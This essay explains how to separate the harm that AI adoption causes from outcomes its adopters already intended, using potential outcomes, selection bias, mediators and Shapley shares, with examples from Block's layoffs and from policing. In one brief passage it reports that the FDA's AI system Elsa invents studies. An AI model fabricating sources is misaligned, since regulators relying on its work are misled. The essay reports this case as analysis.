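# Separating what AI causes from what its adopters already intended

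## Why harm after adoption does not show that AI caused it

Firms, governments and political campaigns that adopt artificial intelligence sometimes go on to do harm, and observers often blame the AI. Whether the AI caused the harm is a question of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other circumstances. The question is hard because organisations choose AI rather than receiving it at random, and they may choose it because they already want to shrink their payroll, watch dissidents or mislead voters. An *adopter* is any firm, agency, campaign or person that chooses to use an AI system. A *motivated adopter* is one that already wanted the outcome people later blame on the AI.

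In late February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). About three weeks earlier, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported that up to a tenth of the workforce was at risk as part of an overhaul. How many people would Block have dismissed without the AI tools?

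Suppose a police force buys facial recognition and arrests more protesters over the following year. The software may have helped officers identify people in a crowd. But the government may have already ordered a crackdown, and the force might have made the same arrests with informers and ordinary cameras. Or suppose a campaign releases a synthetic video of its opponent, and the opponent loses. The campaign might have told the same lie in a leaflet, or the opponent might have been losing anyway.

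### Potential outcomes and selection bias

The standard way to make these questions precise is to give every adopter two potential outcomes. Y₁ is the change in a firm's staff over some period if it adopts AI, and Y₀ is the change over the same period if it does not. The effect of AI on that firm is Y₁ − Y₀. For a firm that adopted, we see only Y₁. Its Y₀ is the *counterfactual*, the change that would have happened without AI. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ over all the firms that adopted is the *effect on adopters*, which statisticians call the average treatment effect on the treated.

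Companies' own explanations do not establish how many layoffs AI caused. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count relies on employers' stated reasons and omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, but AI's real effect on layoffs probably did not fall thirtyfold over a summer in which more businesses adopted it. A few large announcements can shift the count sharply, as can a change in the reasons employers prefer to give. Angelo (2026) reported that a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion found that many had cut staff irrespective of AI adoption.

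The obvious remedy is to compare adopters with non-adopters. The comparison gives

observed gap = (average Y₁ of adopters) − (average Y₀ of non-adopters).

Now subtract the average Y₀ of adopters and add it back. The total does not change, but the terms fall into two groups:

observed gap = (average Y₁ of adopters − average Y₀ of adopters) + (average Y₀ of adopters − average Y₀ of non-adopters).

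The first bracket is the effect on adopters. The second is *selection bias*, the gap between adopters and non-adopters that would exist even if nobody had the AI. So

**observed gap = effect on adopters + selection bias.**

This is arithmetic and holds whatever the reasons for adopting, but it assumes that one firm's adoption does not affect other firms. If adopters win customers from non-adopters, which then lay people off, the non-adopters' figures no longer show what would have happened without AI.

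Goldman's economists found that, outside manufacturing, industries with higher AI adoption have weaker payroll growth, and the bank calls the relationship statistically significant. That means chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether those industries would have grown slowly without AI, and collecting more data will not settle that question.

### A thousand firms

Imagine 1,000 firms of equal size. Of these, 200 already plan to cut staff by 10%, and 160 of those adopt AI. The other 800 have no such plan, and 160 of them also adopt AI. AI makes every firm that uses it cut staff by one percentage point more than it otherwise would.

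| Firms | Number | Change without AI | Change that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned a cut, adopted | 160 | −10% | −11% |
| Planned a cut, did not adopt | 40 | −10% | −10% |
| No plan, adopted | 160 | 0% | −1% |
| No plan, did not adopt | 640 | 0% | 0% |

Half of the 320 adopters cut 11% and half cut 1%, an average change of −6%. Only 40 of the 680 non-adopters cut anything, so their average is −0.6%. The raw gap is −5.4 points, more than five times the true effect of −1 point. Without AI the adopters would have averaged −5%, so selection bias accounts for the other −4.4 points, which is −5 − (−0.6).

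If every firm has 100 employees, the adopters cut 1,920 jobs, 320 of them because of AI. If every adopter named AI as the reason in its press release, a count based on stated reasons would attribute all 1,920 cuts to AI.

Someone who knew which firms already planned to dismiss people could estimate AI's effect by comparing adopters with non-adopters separately among firms with and without a plan. Among firms with a plan, adopters cut 11% of their staff and non-adopters cut 10%. Among firms without one, adopters cut 1% and non-adopters cut none. The difference is one percentage point in both groups. The plan is a *confounder*, something that influences both adoption and the outcome, and comparing only firms that match on it removes its influence. However, firms seldom publish their plans to dismiss people.

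### Where the bias comes from

The most obvious other source of harm is a plan that predates the adoption of AI, but Block shows that even good evidence of such a plan can settle little. Mascarenhas and Mason traced Block's overhaul to 2024, when the company reorganised its reporting lines and set out to run more efficiently. The reported plan covered a tenth of its just under 11,000 employees, or about 1,100 jobs. Even if the later cut of 4,000 included all of these, the plan does not explain the other 3,000 or so. AI may explain them, or a decision to extend the overhaul, or both. Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic but said that it had corrected this in mid-2024, according to DL News. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) linked the announcement both to real fear of displacement and to suspicion that companies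 use AI to disguise ordinary cost-cutting. Block's shares rose by more than 20% on the news, which gives other executives a reason to offer the same explanation whether or not it is true, though investors may have been responding to the cut itself.

In reverse causation, the outcome drives the adoption. For example, a firm that cannot fill its vacancies buys AI software to do the work, and a later study finds that firms with AI have fewer staff. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's impact on labour, notes that labour shortages, wage growth and shifting demand can all drive AI investment. A shrinking firm may also adopt AI as one of several ways to cut costs. Similarly, if police forces with more cameras make more arrests, the cameras may have led to the arrests, or unrest may have prompted the forces to buy cameras. Reverse causation can also explain good outcomes. Yu, Fleming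 and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used annual regulatory filings to score how deeply large American companies had adopted AI. The study, which makes no causal claim, found that technology firms with a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets had gone further with AI. Investors may have rewarded the AI adoption, or highly valued companies may have been more able and willing to invest in AI.

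A common shock changes both AI adoption and the outcome being studied. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while interest rates were rising and technology companies were about to cut back. Any study that compares the years before and after its release will attribute some of the effects of those changes to AI. Employers themselves describe a mix of causes. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count of announced job cuts in the United States, quotes an executive who attributed November's rise to both economic conditions and companies reorganising around automation and AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters over the same months removes the effect of a shock that hits both groups equally, but not of one that hits adopters harder, as higher interest rates might if adopters are mostly technology firms. Slower changes can bias the comparison in the same way. *Organizational Technology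 Ladders* (2026) estimates that a 10-point higher share of remote work raises the share of generative AI skills in a firm's hiring by about 0.7 points. If remote work also changes how many people a firm employs, or where, a study that ignores it will attribute that change to AI.

The hardest source of error to detect is adoption in expectation of a change. A retailer that foresees a bad year may install a chatbot now, and a police force that expects protests after an election may buy cameras in the spring. Neither has decided on the outcome, and their records show no change yet, so matching them with similar organisations on past figures will not catch the difference. Lee points out that firms also deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, and if they judge well, the effect on adopters will be a poor guide to what AI would do in the firms that held back.

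Sometimes the expectation concerns AI itself. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) draws on a survey of executives which suggests that companies are reducing headcount in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. In such a firm, belief in AI may well have led to layoffs even though its AI software has replaced nobody. Whether that counts as harm by AI depends on whether "without AI" means without the system or without the excitement about it.

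### How adopters differ, and harm that selection hides

This matters mainly because adopters differ from non-adopters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because larger firms were more likely to use AI.

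In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, its product for large workplaces, to the finances of listed American firms. In 2024 the median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2,275 million, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and $210 million. Some adopters had already signed up by then, so these medians alone cannot show whether adopters were larger before they adopted. Earlier data show that they were, since firms already in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt. Firms that had spent more per employee on sales, management and administration over the years to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were also more likely to adopt, but that link weakens and loses statistical significance when technology and research-heavy companies are excluded. If anything, the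 study may understate the differences between adopters and non-adopters, because some of its "non-adopters" probably use a competitor's AI.

Large, rich firms are not the obvious candidates for mass layoffs, and many of them are growing. If growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, selection bias can make its effect on jobs look better than it is. In the example of the thousand firms, if the 200 with a plan intended to *grow* by 10% and everything else stayed the same, adopters would grow 5% without AI and 4% with it, while non-adopters would grow 0.6%. The raw gap of +3.4 points would make AI appear to create jobs, even though it removes one in every hundred at each firm that uses it.

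Something like this may have happened in real data. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) identified adopters among more than 13,000 listed companies worldwide from what managers said on quarterly earnings calls. Adopters were larger, more profitable and faster-growing before they adopted. In the March version of the study, AI's estimated effect on yearly employment growth was −0.2 percentage points when adopters were compared with all non-adopters, too small to distinguish from zero. When Rice and Guerrini paired each adopter with a non-adopter of similar size, profitability, sector and earlier growth, the estimate was −1.1 points, which chance would be unlikely to produce.

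The 0.9-point gap between these estimates may reflect differences between the samples as well as selection bias, because the paired sample leaves out adopters from before 2020 and those with no close match. The paper also calls the direction of the bias unambiguous because adopters were already growing faster. But both estimates measure each firm against its own past, which removes any steady advantage in growth. A firm that adopts at the top of a boom would slow down afterwards even without AI, which would make AI look worse than it is.

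Pairing also controls only for what the accounts record. Rice and Guerrini warn that restructuring plans they cannot observe may coincide with the announcement of AI. If that happened often, the comparison with all non-adopters could have hidden a harm, and the paired comparison could have exaggerated it.

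## Stating the claim: AI compared with what

The effect of AI on an adopter, Y₁ − Y₀, is a difference between two situations, but people who make public claims about AI usually describe only one. Someone who complains that facial recognition increases repression describes what happens with the software but not what would happen without it. To make the complaint testable, a researcher has to specify the system, the adopter, the outcome, the period and the alternative. One testable version is that in cities where the police began automatically matching camera footage against identity-card photographs, they detained more people per protest over the next two years than they would have if officers had kept searching the footage by eye.

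Changing any of these parts can change the answer. If people stay at home because they fear the cameras, detentions may fall while repression rises, so a count of detentions would mislead. The fear may also take a year to spread, so studies of the first six months and the first three years could reach opposite conclusions. If the study treats a single police force as the adopter, it will miss any officers the interior ministry moves to another city once the software has freed them from their old work.

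A claim about AI should also specify which systems it covers. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems a death sentence for civic institutions such as the rule of law, higher education and a free press. They use "AI" to mean language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as content moderation. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI who admires the paper, wrote in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that he hoped they would add "Generative" to the paper's title. A study of chatbots in universities would provide evidence about the claim limited to generative AI, but little about facial recognition.

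### Choosing the alternative

Suppose that a police force uses facial recognition to identify 400 protesters in a year. The figures below are invented.

| What the force does instead | Protesters identified | Difference facial recognition makes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it does not search the footage | 50 | 350 |
| Older tool: officers search the footage by eye | 200 | 200 |
| Hired labour: it spends the same money on extra analysts | 300 | 100 |
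| Next-best means: it searches by eye and pays informers | 340 | 60 |

All four differences are correct, but they measure different things. The 350 measures what the software does for a force that would otherwise do nothing. The 100 compares the identifications the money bought with those it would have bought if spent on wages. Only the 60 uses the counterfactual as defined earlier, because it compares what the force did with what it would actually have done without the software. A legislator considering a ban on facial recognition also needs that figure, because a force that loses the software will turn to informers.

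The choice of comparison can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India, describes the economist Leigh Linden's randomised trials of computers in Indian and Colombian schools. He reports that computers helped pupils when they supplemented a teacher's lessons and hurt pupils when they replaced the teacher. The first case compares the computer with the same lesson without one, and the second compares it with a teacher.

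A claim should also state which firms go without AI in the comparison. A firm that gives up AI while its rivals keep it may lose customers and cut jobs as a result. If every firm gave it up, none would lose customers for that reason. The firm therefore has two counterfactuals, one relevant to its own managers and the other to a government that might restrict AI across the industry.

### Five relations between motive and AI

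Once we specify the alternative, "they would have done it anyway" is a claim about Y₀ that can be true or false. Knowing that an adopter wanted the outcome does not show whether the claim is true, because motive and AI can be related in at least five ways.

| AI's role | What the adopter wanted before AI | The outcome without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | The outcome | The same |
| Cheaper route | The outcome, which it could already bring about | The same, at greater cost |
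| Makes the end feasible | The outcome, which it could not bring about | Does not happen |
| Unintended effect | Something else | Does not happen |
| Source of the intention | Something else, until AI suggested this | Does not happen |

AI is a pretext when a manager says that software replaced people the manager would have dismissed anyway, as some observers suspected at Block. In that case, AI has no effect on jobs.

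A cheaper way to reach the same outcome also leaves that outcome unchanged in principle, but adopters usually do more of something when it costs less. A police force that can search footage at a tenth of the cost may search far more of it. A study should therefore measure how much the adopter does as well as what it pays, because the extra searches may be the real effect of AI.

Knowing what an adopter already intended is least useful for estimating AI's effect when AI makes the goal feasible. A government may have wanted for decades to identify everyone in a crowd of 100,000 but never had enough officers to do it. Y₀, the number of people it would identify without the software, is close to zero, so the software accounts for nearly all the identifications.

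Sometimes the harm serves nobody's purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite reports that Elsa, an AI system to which the US Food and Drug Administration gave parts of its approval process, invents studies. The agency presumably adopted Elsa to speed up reviews.

AI can also give its adopter a new purpose. Archon Fung, who studies democratic governance, argued in Boston Review in 2010 that intentions often become clear only after people start using a technology. He suggested that the people who brought mobile phones to Nigeria probably did not guess that sharing market prices would be one of the main benefits. Similarly, a police chief who buys cameras to find stolen cars may notice that they also record who attends a protest, and only then decide to keep a list of the protesters.

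### When a plan is part of the effect

In the example of the thousand firms, the plan to cut staff was a confounder, and comparing firms with the same plan recovered AI's effect. The same comparison fails when AI led the firms to plan the cuts.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 of 200 firms are chosen at random to get an AI system, so there is no selection bias. Of the 100 firms with AI, 60 plan to cut a tenth of their staff. Twenty of these would have planned the cut anyway, and 40 plan it because they expect the system to do the work. Of the 100 firms without AI, 20 plan the same cut. Every firm that plans a cut makes it, and the others cut no one. Firms with AI therefore cut 6% of their staff on average and firms without it cut 2%, so the effect of AI on staffing is −4 percentage points.

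Now control for the plan. Among firms with a plan, those with AI cut 10% and those without AI cut 10%. Among firms without a plan, nobody cuts anything. The estimated effect is zero in both groups, even though AI led 40 firms to dismiss people. The plan is here a *mediator*, something AI changes that then changes the outcome, and holding it fixed removes the very route by which AI had its effect. In arrows:

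- confounder: AI adoption ← plan → job cuts
- mediator: AI → plan → job cuts

Controlling for a mediator can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose that firms planning cuts for reasons other than AI were responding to a collapse in sales, and that they cut more deeply. Among firms that planned cuts, all of those without AI have collapsing sales, but only a third of those with AI do. The firms with AI would then cut fewer people than the others that planned cuts, and AI would appear to save jobs.

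Data on a firm's AI use, plans and cuts cannot show whether AI led to the plan or the plan led the firm to adopt AI. The researcher has to find out what prompted the plan, and the date the firm bought the software is not enough to establish that. A board may approve layoffs in March because it expects to install an AI system in September, so a plan made before the system arrived can still be a result of AI. In such a case the claim has to be about the effect of expecting AI, and the comparison is with a board that has no reason to expect software to do the work. A plan can also be only partly due to AI. If a firm approved a 5% cut before anyone there considered AI and raised it to 10% afterwards, the researcher should control for the original 5% but not for the increase.

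### Dividing an effect between motive and AI

Often a motive would have led to some harm without AI and leads to more with it. Suppose a researcher scores repression in four otherwise similar cities, with higher scores meaning more repression.

| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No motive to repress** | 2 | 2 |
| **Motive to repress** | 10 | 16 |

AI adds 6 points where the government wants to repress and none where it does not. The motive to repress adds 8 points without AI and 14 with it. The city with both scores 14 points more than the city with neither. Motive alone produces 8 of those points, and the other 6, which statisticians call an interaction, appear only when both are present.

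To measure how much of the 14-point difference is due to AI, we can use the usual legal "but-for" test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the cause in question. Without the AI, the score would have been 10 instead of 16, so AI accounts for 6 of the 14 points, or 43%. Without the motive, the score would have been 2, so the motive accounts for all 14, or 100%. The shares add up to 143% because the 6 points that need both causes are counted twice. But-for shares add up to 100% only when each cause has the same effect with or without the other.

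The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces jointly, gives shares that add up to the total. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. If motive comes first, it adds 8 and AI then adds 6. If AI comes first, it adds 0 and motive then adds 14. The averages are 3 for AI and 11 for motive, which in effect splits the disputed 6 points equally.

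Splitting the 6 points equally is a convention. A rule that assigned all 6 to the motive, because the government chose to repress, would also add up to 14 and fit the same four scores. So would a rule that assigned all 6 to AI, because the AI arrived last. The table gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, so a court that wants to apportion blame needs a moral reason for its choice. The Shapley share also doesn't predict the effect of any policy. Removing the AI lowers the score by 6, although the AI's Shapley share is 3.

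The table also shows why a study should report who adopted the software. If every adopter is motivated, the average effect on adopters is 6. If one in five is motivated, the same software has an average effect of 1.2. A careless comparison of motivated adopters with unmotivated non-adopters gives a difference of 16 − 2 = 14, of which 8 points are selection bias.

### Does technology only amplify what people want?

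We assumed in the example that AI has no effect without motive, and scholars of technology have long disputed whether real technologies behave that way. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, argues that they largely do. He holds that information technology has a "multiplicative, and not additive" effect on what people and institutions already intend and can do. The four scores fit this exactly if we count from the baseline of 2. Motive raises repression by 8 points without AI and by 14 with it, so AI multiplies the effect of motive by 1.75. Without motive, there is no effect to multiply, so AI adds nothing. If the effect were additive, AI would add the same number of points with or without motive.

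Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor communities to speed up development. Most could not cover their costs, and many closed within months or years. Customers mainly played games, watched films and looked at adult content. The few that did well almost always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. This is suggestive, but such charities and entrepreneurs may also choose more promising villages, and Toyama concedes that the research is limited in rigour and scale.

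Toyama reads a successful project in Niger the same way. Mobile phones improved adult literacy there, but they supplemented an intensive eight-month course run by the charity Catholic Relief Services, and he concludes that the phones magnified the course's effect. This case belongs in the row of the table where motive and ability are present. He also claims that phones are useless for literacy without such a course, but that claim concerns the other row, for which the project provides no evidence.

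Fung's point about intentions directly challenges this view, since a technology cannot merely amplify a purpose that it has helped to create. Toyama replied that expecting technology to create intent is "wishful thinking". Each is right about some motives. A phone will not make a tired labourer want to study accounting, but it may give a farmer who already wants more money the idea of checking prices in the next town. In the farmer's case, the phone amplified an intention if "intention" means earning more, but created one if it means checking prices.

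This ambiguity affects whether the theory can be tested. If a wish for profit, control or convenience counts as prior intent, then every adopter has it and no result could contradict Toyama. A fair test would have to measure a specific motive, such as a wish to detain protesters, before the adopter had reason to think about AI. Toyama's shorter statement of what he calls the Law of Amplification, on his university page, is also looser than multiplication. He applies it "for the most part" and allows for a negative impact where people are merely indifferent. In a profile by Hindi (2026), *Are we doomed by AI?*, he worries about people who let ChatGPT write their first drafts: "We lose something in not doing it ourselves." Someone who asks for a draft does not usually want to lose a skill, so this looks more like an unintended effect than an amplified wish.

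The best-known case for the opposing view is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner, a political theorist, argues that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority". He does not think that technology develops by itself and then reshapes society. He sees "obvious wisdom" in the view that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, but thinks this view is incomplete. His famous example is the bridges over the parkways from New York to the Long Island beaches. He suggests that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses to keep out poorer people, many of them Black.

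The sociologist Bernward Joerges reports in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that Winner's story about Moses's bridges is contrary to fact. Mark Coeckelbergh accepts the correction in *The Public Thing* but maintains that artefacts can have political consequences whether or not anyone intends them. That may well be so, but the bridges are an awkward example, because even in Winner's telling Moses intended the outcome. If the story were true, it would show that the motive can belong to the designer, since a low bridge keeps buses out even under a later official who would like to let them in. In the same way, an agency with no wish to repress could buy software that someone else designed for repression, and a researcher who asked only about the agency's motives would put the case in the wrong row.

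### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

Hartzog and Silbey apply a version of the design view to AI. They say that the harm comes from using AI systems as designed, and they deny that the systems merely help leaders do "what they were going to do anyway, only more cost-effectively". Their argument relies on affordances, the properties of a thing that invite some uses and discourage others. A mug, for example, invites lifting. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which courts and hospitals put into practice.

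They describe three routes to harm. AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, so staff lose practice and stop passing on what they know. It hides rules and moral choices inside software, so the people who apply or live under a rule have less chance to question it. And it replaces contact between colleagues, which weakens the trust people in an institution need to argue and adapt.

Hartzog and Silbey's leading example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. They write that it used AI to watch federal employees and to combine data that agencies had kept apart for privacy reasons, and that it gave automated systems the work of people who might have resisted. But DOGE's leaders wanted to shrink the agencies, so it belongs in the cell with both motive and AI. We cannot tell how much the AI added unless we know what the same leaders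 would have done without it. Elsa is better evidence for the design view, because no official wanted invented studies.

The article also cites a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever gets it. Half thought the colleague who sent it was less capable afterwards, and 42% thought the colleague was less trustworthy. The survey has no comparison with equally bad memos written by hand, so it may show only that people dislike careless work.

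Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, makes this kind of objection to the whole argument. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what AI is supposed to be worse than, and suspects the answer is institutions as they ought to be. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell in 2026, describes Perlman's example of legal help. An imperfect chatbot looks bad beside a competent lawyer, but many people who need a lawyer cannot get one, and their realistic alternative is no help at all.

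Hartzog and Silbey have a partial answer. They admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and say in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily repair them, but they claim that adding AI makes them worse. That claim implies the right comparison, which is with the same flawed institution without AI, though most of their examples do not make it. Horwitz himself thinks the objection is somewhat beside the point. He suggests reading the paper as a case for precaution, because waiting to measure the damage is unwise if it would be catastrophic and irreversible. But he also doubts that AI started the trouble. He traces the decline of respect for institutional roles to events such as the 2020 staff revolt at the *New York Times*, and wonders whether AI is an "accelerant" of a decline that was already under way.

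An accelerant is an amplifier, so the two sides are closer here than they appear. Hartzog and Silbey write that short-term political and financial incentives amplify the worst aspects of AI, while Toyama would say that AI amplifies the incentives. Both descriptions refer to the same 6 points in the two-by-two table. The sides disagree about the top row, where the adopter does not want to do harm.

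### One claim in testable form

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that "the more AI systems are deployed, the less durable and adaptable institutions become". One testable version concerns offices that decide claims for disability benefits: *when a language model drafts the decisions, an office takes longer to apply a changed rule correctly, over the two years after adoption, than it would have taken with the same number of staff and the template letters it used before.*

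Reviewers who do not know which offices use AI could measure the outcome by grading a sample of decisions after each court ruling that changes who is eligible, and counting the days until 95% are correct. "The more" becomes a prediction that this delay grows with the share of decisions the model drafts. The delay could easily shrink instead, since an agency that updates one model may change every office's drafts overnight. Hartzog and Silbey might reply that the adaptation they care about is officials being able to question rules, not obeying new ones quickly. To cover this, the study could also measure how often officials tell their superiors that a rule is producing unfair results.

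To test their view against Toyama's, the study should record whether each office's managers wanted to cut staff or avoid appeals before the model was available. If AI slows adaptation only in offices where managers wanted this, amplification explains the result better, but if it also slows adaptation in the other offices, the design view gains support. The analysis should not control for the departure of experienced staff who leave because the model has taken over their work, since their departure is part of the model's effect. The condition about staff numbers applies only to the alternative, where the office keeps the people it would have had without AI.

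## Establishing who adopted AI, when and why

To run the test on disability offices, a researcher would need to know which offices use the model, when they began using it and what their managers wanted beforehand. Organisations seldom publish these facts, so researchers piece them together from records kept for other purposes.

### What the records of adoption miss

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
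|---|---|---|
| Procurement contracts | A public body's purchases, with supplier, price and date | Free tools, secret purchases, and whether anyone used the system |
| Job postings for AI roles | Firms that hire people to build or run AI | Firms that buy finished software and need no specialists |
| Spending data | Payments to AI suppliers, month by month | AI that comes bundled with other software, and tools that staff pay for themselves |
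| Vendor usage logs | What people do with one product, and how much | Rival products, and people who use none |
| Surveys linked to official registers | Users and non-users, together with their payroll records | Use that the respondent does not know about |
| Exposure scores | How much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does | Whether any particular firm adopted it |

Some of these gaps bias a study in a predictable direction. A firm that advertises for machine-learning engineers is usually expanding, so a study that identifies adopters through job postings tends to find growing firms. Studies of surveillance in China rely on procurement databases, which contain only the contracts that agencies publish, and an agency that buys tools for repression has a reason not to publish those contracts.

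Surveys of firms come closest to a full list of adopters and non-adopters, because a statistical agency can draw its sample from a register of all firms. But the manager who fills in the form may not know that half the sales team uses ChatGPT. Surveys of workers avoid that problem, but they often have too few respondents to give reliable figures for individual occupations, as Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?*.

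Vendor logs can date adoption more precisely, but they cover less of an organisation's AI use. Chatterji and colleagues date each organisation's adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise to the week it opened a paid workspace. Their records leave out employees' personal accounts, OpenAI's other subscriptions, and software that calls its models directly. Their comparison group excludes known customers of OpenAI's other products, but not customers of rival companies. The logs also track changes in use after adoption, which a yes-or-no measure misses. Among firms that had joined by June 2025, the amount of text the product generated grew almost fourfold by March 2026.

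### Wrong labels and wrong dates

Suppose AI makes every firm that uses it cut 4% of its staff, and no firm would cut anyone otherwise. A researcher takes 100 adopters and 100 non-adopters from one vendor's customer list. But 20 of the listed adopters bought licences that nobody uses, and 30 of the listed non-adopters use a rival product. The listed adopters cut 3.2% of their staff on average, and the listed non-adopters cut 1.2%. The gap is 2 points, half the true effect. In general,

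observed gap = true effect × (share of listed adopters that use AI − share of listed non-adopters that use AI),

which here is −4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = −2.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose instead that the researcher finds the adopters through press releases, and that the 20 firms without AI were going to cut 15% of their staff anyway and gave AI as the reason. The listed adopters now cut 6.2% on average, and the gap grows to 5 points, more than the true effect.

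A wrong adoption date can make an effect of AI look like a motive for adopting it. For example, a hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees and would stay that size without AI. In January its staff start using chatbots on personal accounts, which causes the firm to lose ten jobs a month. In July it signs a company-wide contract, and the vendor's records give July as the date of adoption. The firm lost 60 jobs in the six months before that date and another 60 in the six months after. A researcher using the vendor's date would conclude that the firm was already shrinking and that AI made no difference, although AI caused all 120 job losses.

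Dating adoption too early makes its effect look smaller. If a firm announces a system in January, nobody uses it until July, and ten jobs a month disappear from then on, the average loss over the year starting in January is five jobs a month.

Several dates are therefore worth recording for each adopter: when managers first discussed the system, when they announced it, when they signed the contract, when staff first used it and when most staff were using it. If the estimated effect changes a lot depending on which date is used, the study should report the estimate for each date.

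### What platform logs measure

Many studies of AI and jobs lack data on which firms adopted AI and instead use *AI exposure*, a score for how much of a job's work AI could do or already does. Each occupation gets a single score, so lawyers at a firm that forbids AI have the same score as lawyers at a firm that requires it.

Scores for what AI could do come from experts or language models that rate the tasks in each job, while scores for what people use it for come from the logs of products such as Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The two can disagree. A Brookings analysis of recent research notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. It also warns that exposure may go together with other differences between jobs, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic or how easily the work can move online.

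Platform logs also mix what AI can do with who uses the platform. Suppose AI could do half the work of 100 programmers and half the work of 100 clerks, but only 40 of the programmers and 4 of the clerks use a company's coding assistant. A score that counts conversations would make programmers look ten times as exposed as clerks. If the company then launches an office product and 36 more clerks sign up, the clerks' score rises tenfold, although AI can do no more of their work than before.

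Real platforms are about this lopsided. Computing and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, according to Yin and Ogut, but make up 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produce 0.7% of conversations. Leaving aside random error and differences in which tasks people bring to the platform, Yin and Ogut write the platform's score as

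platform score = (share of conversations ÷ share of employment) × true exposure.

To test how much the choice of platform data matters, researchers ran one analysis of employment ten times, changing only the platform data that supplied the conversation shares. The workers, the method and the ratings of what AI can do stayed the same. The estimated link between exposure and employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer users to its enterprise users reversed its sign. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not fix this, because it would only describe those users more precisely.

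Yin and Ogut divide the score by the ratio in brackets, so that each occupation counts according to its share of the workforce. This shrank the estimated link by 93% for a score that used Claude data and by 42% for one that used Copilot data, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. The adjustment cannot correct for differences within an occupation, such as any gap between the tasks programmers bring to Claude and the tasks programmers do in general. It may also remove real differences in adoption, since programmers probably do use AI more than cooks. A study of what AI could do should exclude those differences, but a study of what AI has already done needs them. Yin and Ogut recommend distinguishing what AI can do, which workers have adopted it, and how much those workers use it.

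### Evidence of motive

The best evidence of motive is what an adopter wrote or did before it had any reason to think about AI. A budget that cuts payroll, or a restructuring plan with a specific figure and date, is strong evidence because it commits the organisation to act. Earnings calls are easier to obtain, but managers use them to please investors, and a promise of "efficiency" may mean very little.

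For governments, earlier unrest shows that officials had an occasion to repress, but not that they wanted to. Past conduct is better evidence of intent. A police force that detained protesters after each of the last three elections would probably do so after the next one. But past conduct also depends on what an adopter was able to do. A government that has long wanted to repress but lacked the means will have a clean record, and AI may make the most difference in such cases.

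A researcher who knows that a firm later dismissed half its staff is likely to see hints of a plan to do so in its old documents. To prevent this, the researcher should write the coding rules before opening the files. A simple scale gives 0 to documents that show no wish to cut staff, 1 to general talk about costs, and 2 to a plan with a number and a date. Firms that left no documents need a separate code, because they may still have had a plan, and private firms leave far fewer records than listed ones. One person then collects documents from the same kinds of source for adopters and non-adopters, deletes names and any mention of AI or later events, and gives the documents to two coders who work separately.

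A language model could code the documents cheaply, but its training data may include news reports about the layoffs, and it may recognise a firm from its line of business. The researcher can ask the model to name each firm, then have human coders handle the documents of any firm it names correctly.

Choosing the cut-off date involves a trade-off. Documents from before ChatGPT's release cannot reflect hopes for ChatGPT, but a plan from 2021 is weak evidence of what a firm wanted in 2026. Later documents are more relevant but may contain plans that AI inspired. Coding the documents at two dates helps show when a plan emerged. If a firm scores 0 in 2022 and 2 in 2025, AI may have prompted the plan, which would make the plan a mediator, and controlling for it could hide part of AI's effect.

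Once the coding is finished, the researcher can test the scale on firms that never adopted AI. Those that scored 2 should have later cut more staff than those that scored 0. If they did not, the scale is a poor measure of intentions.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

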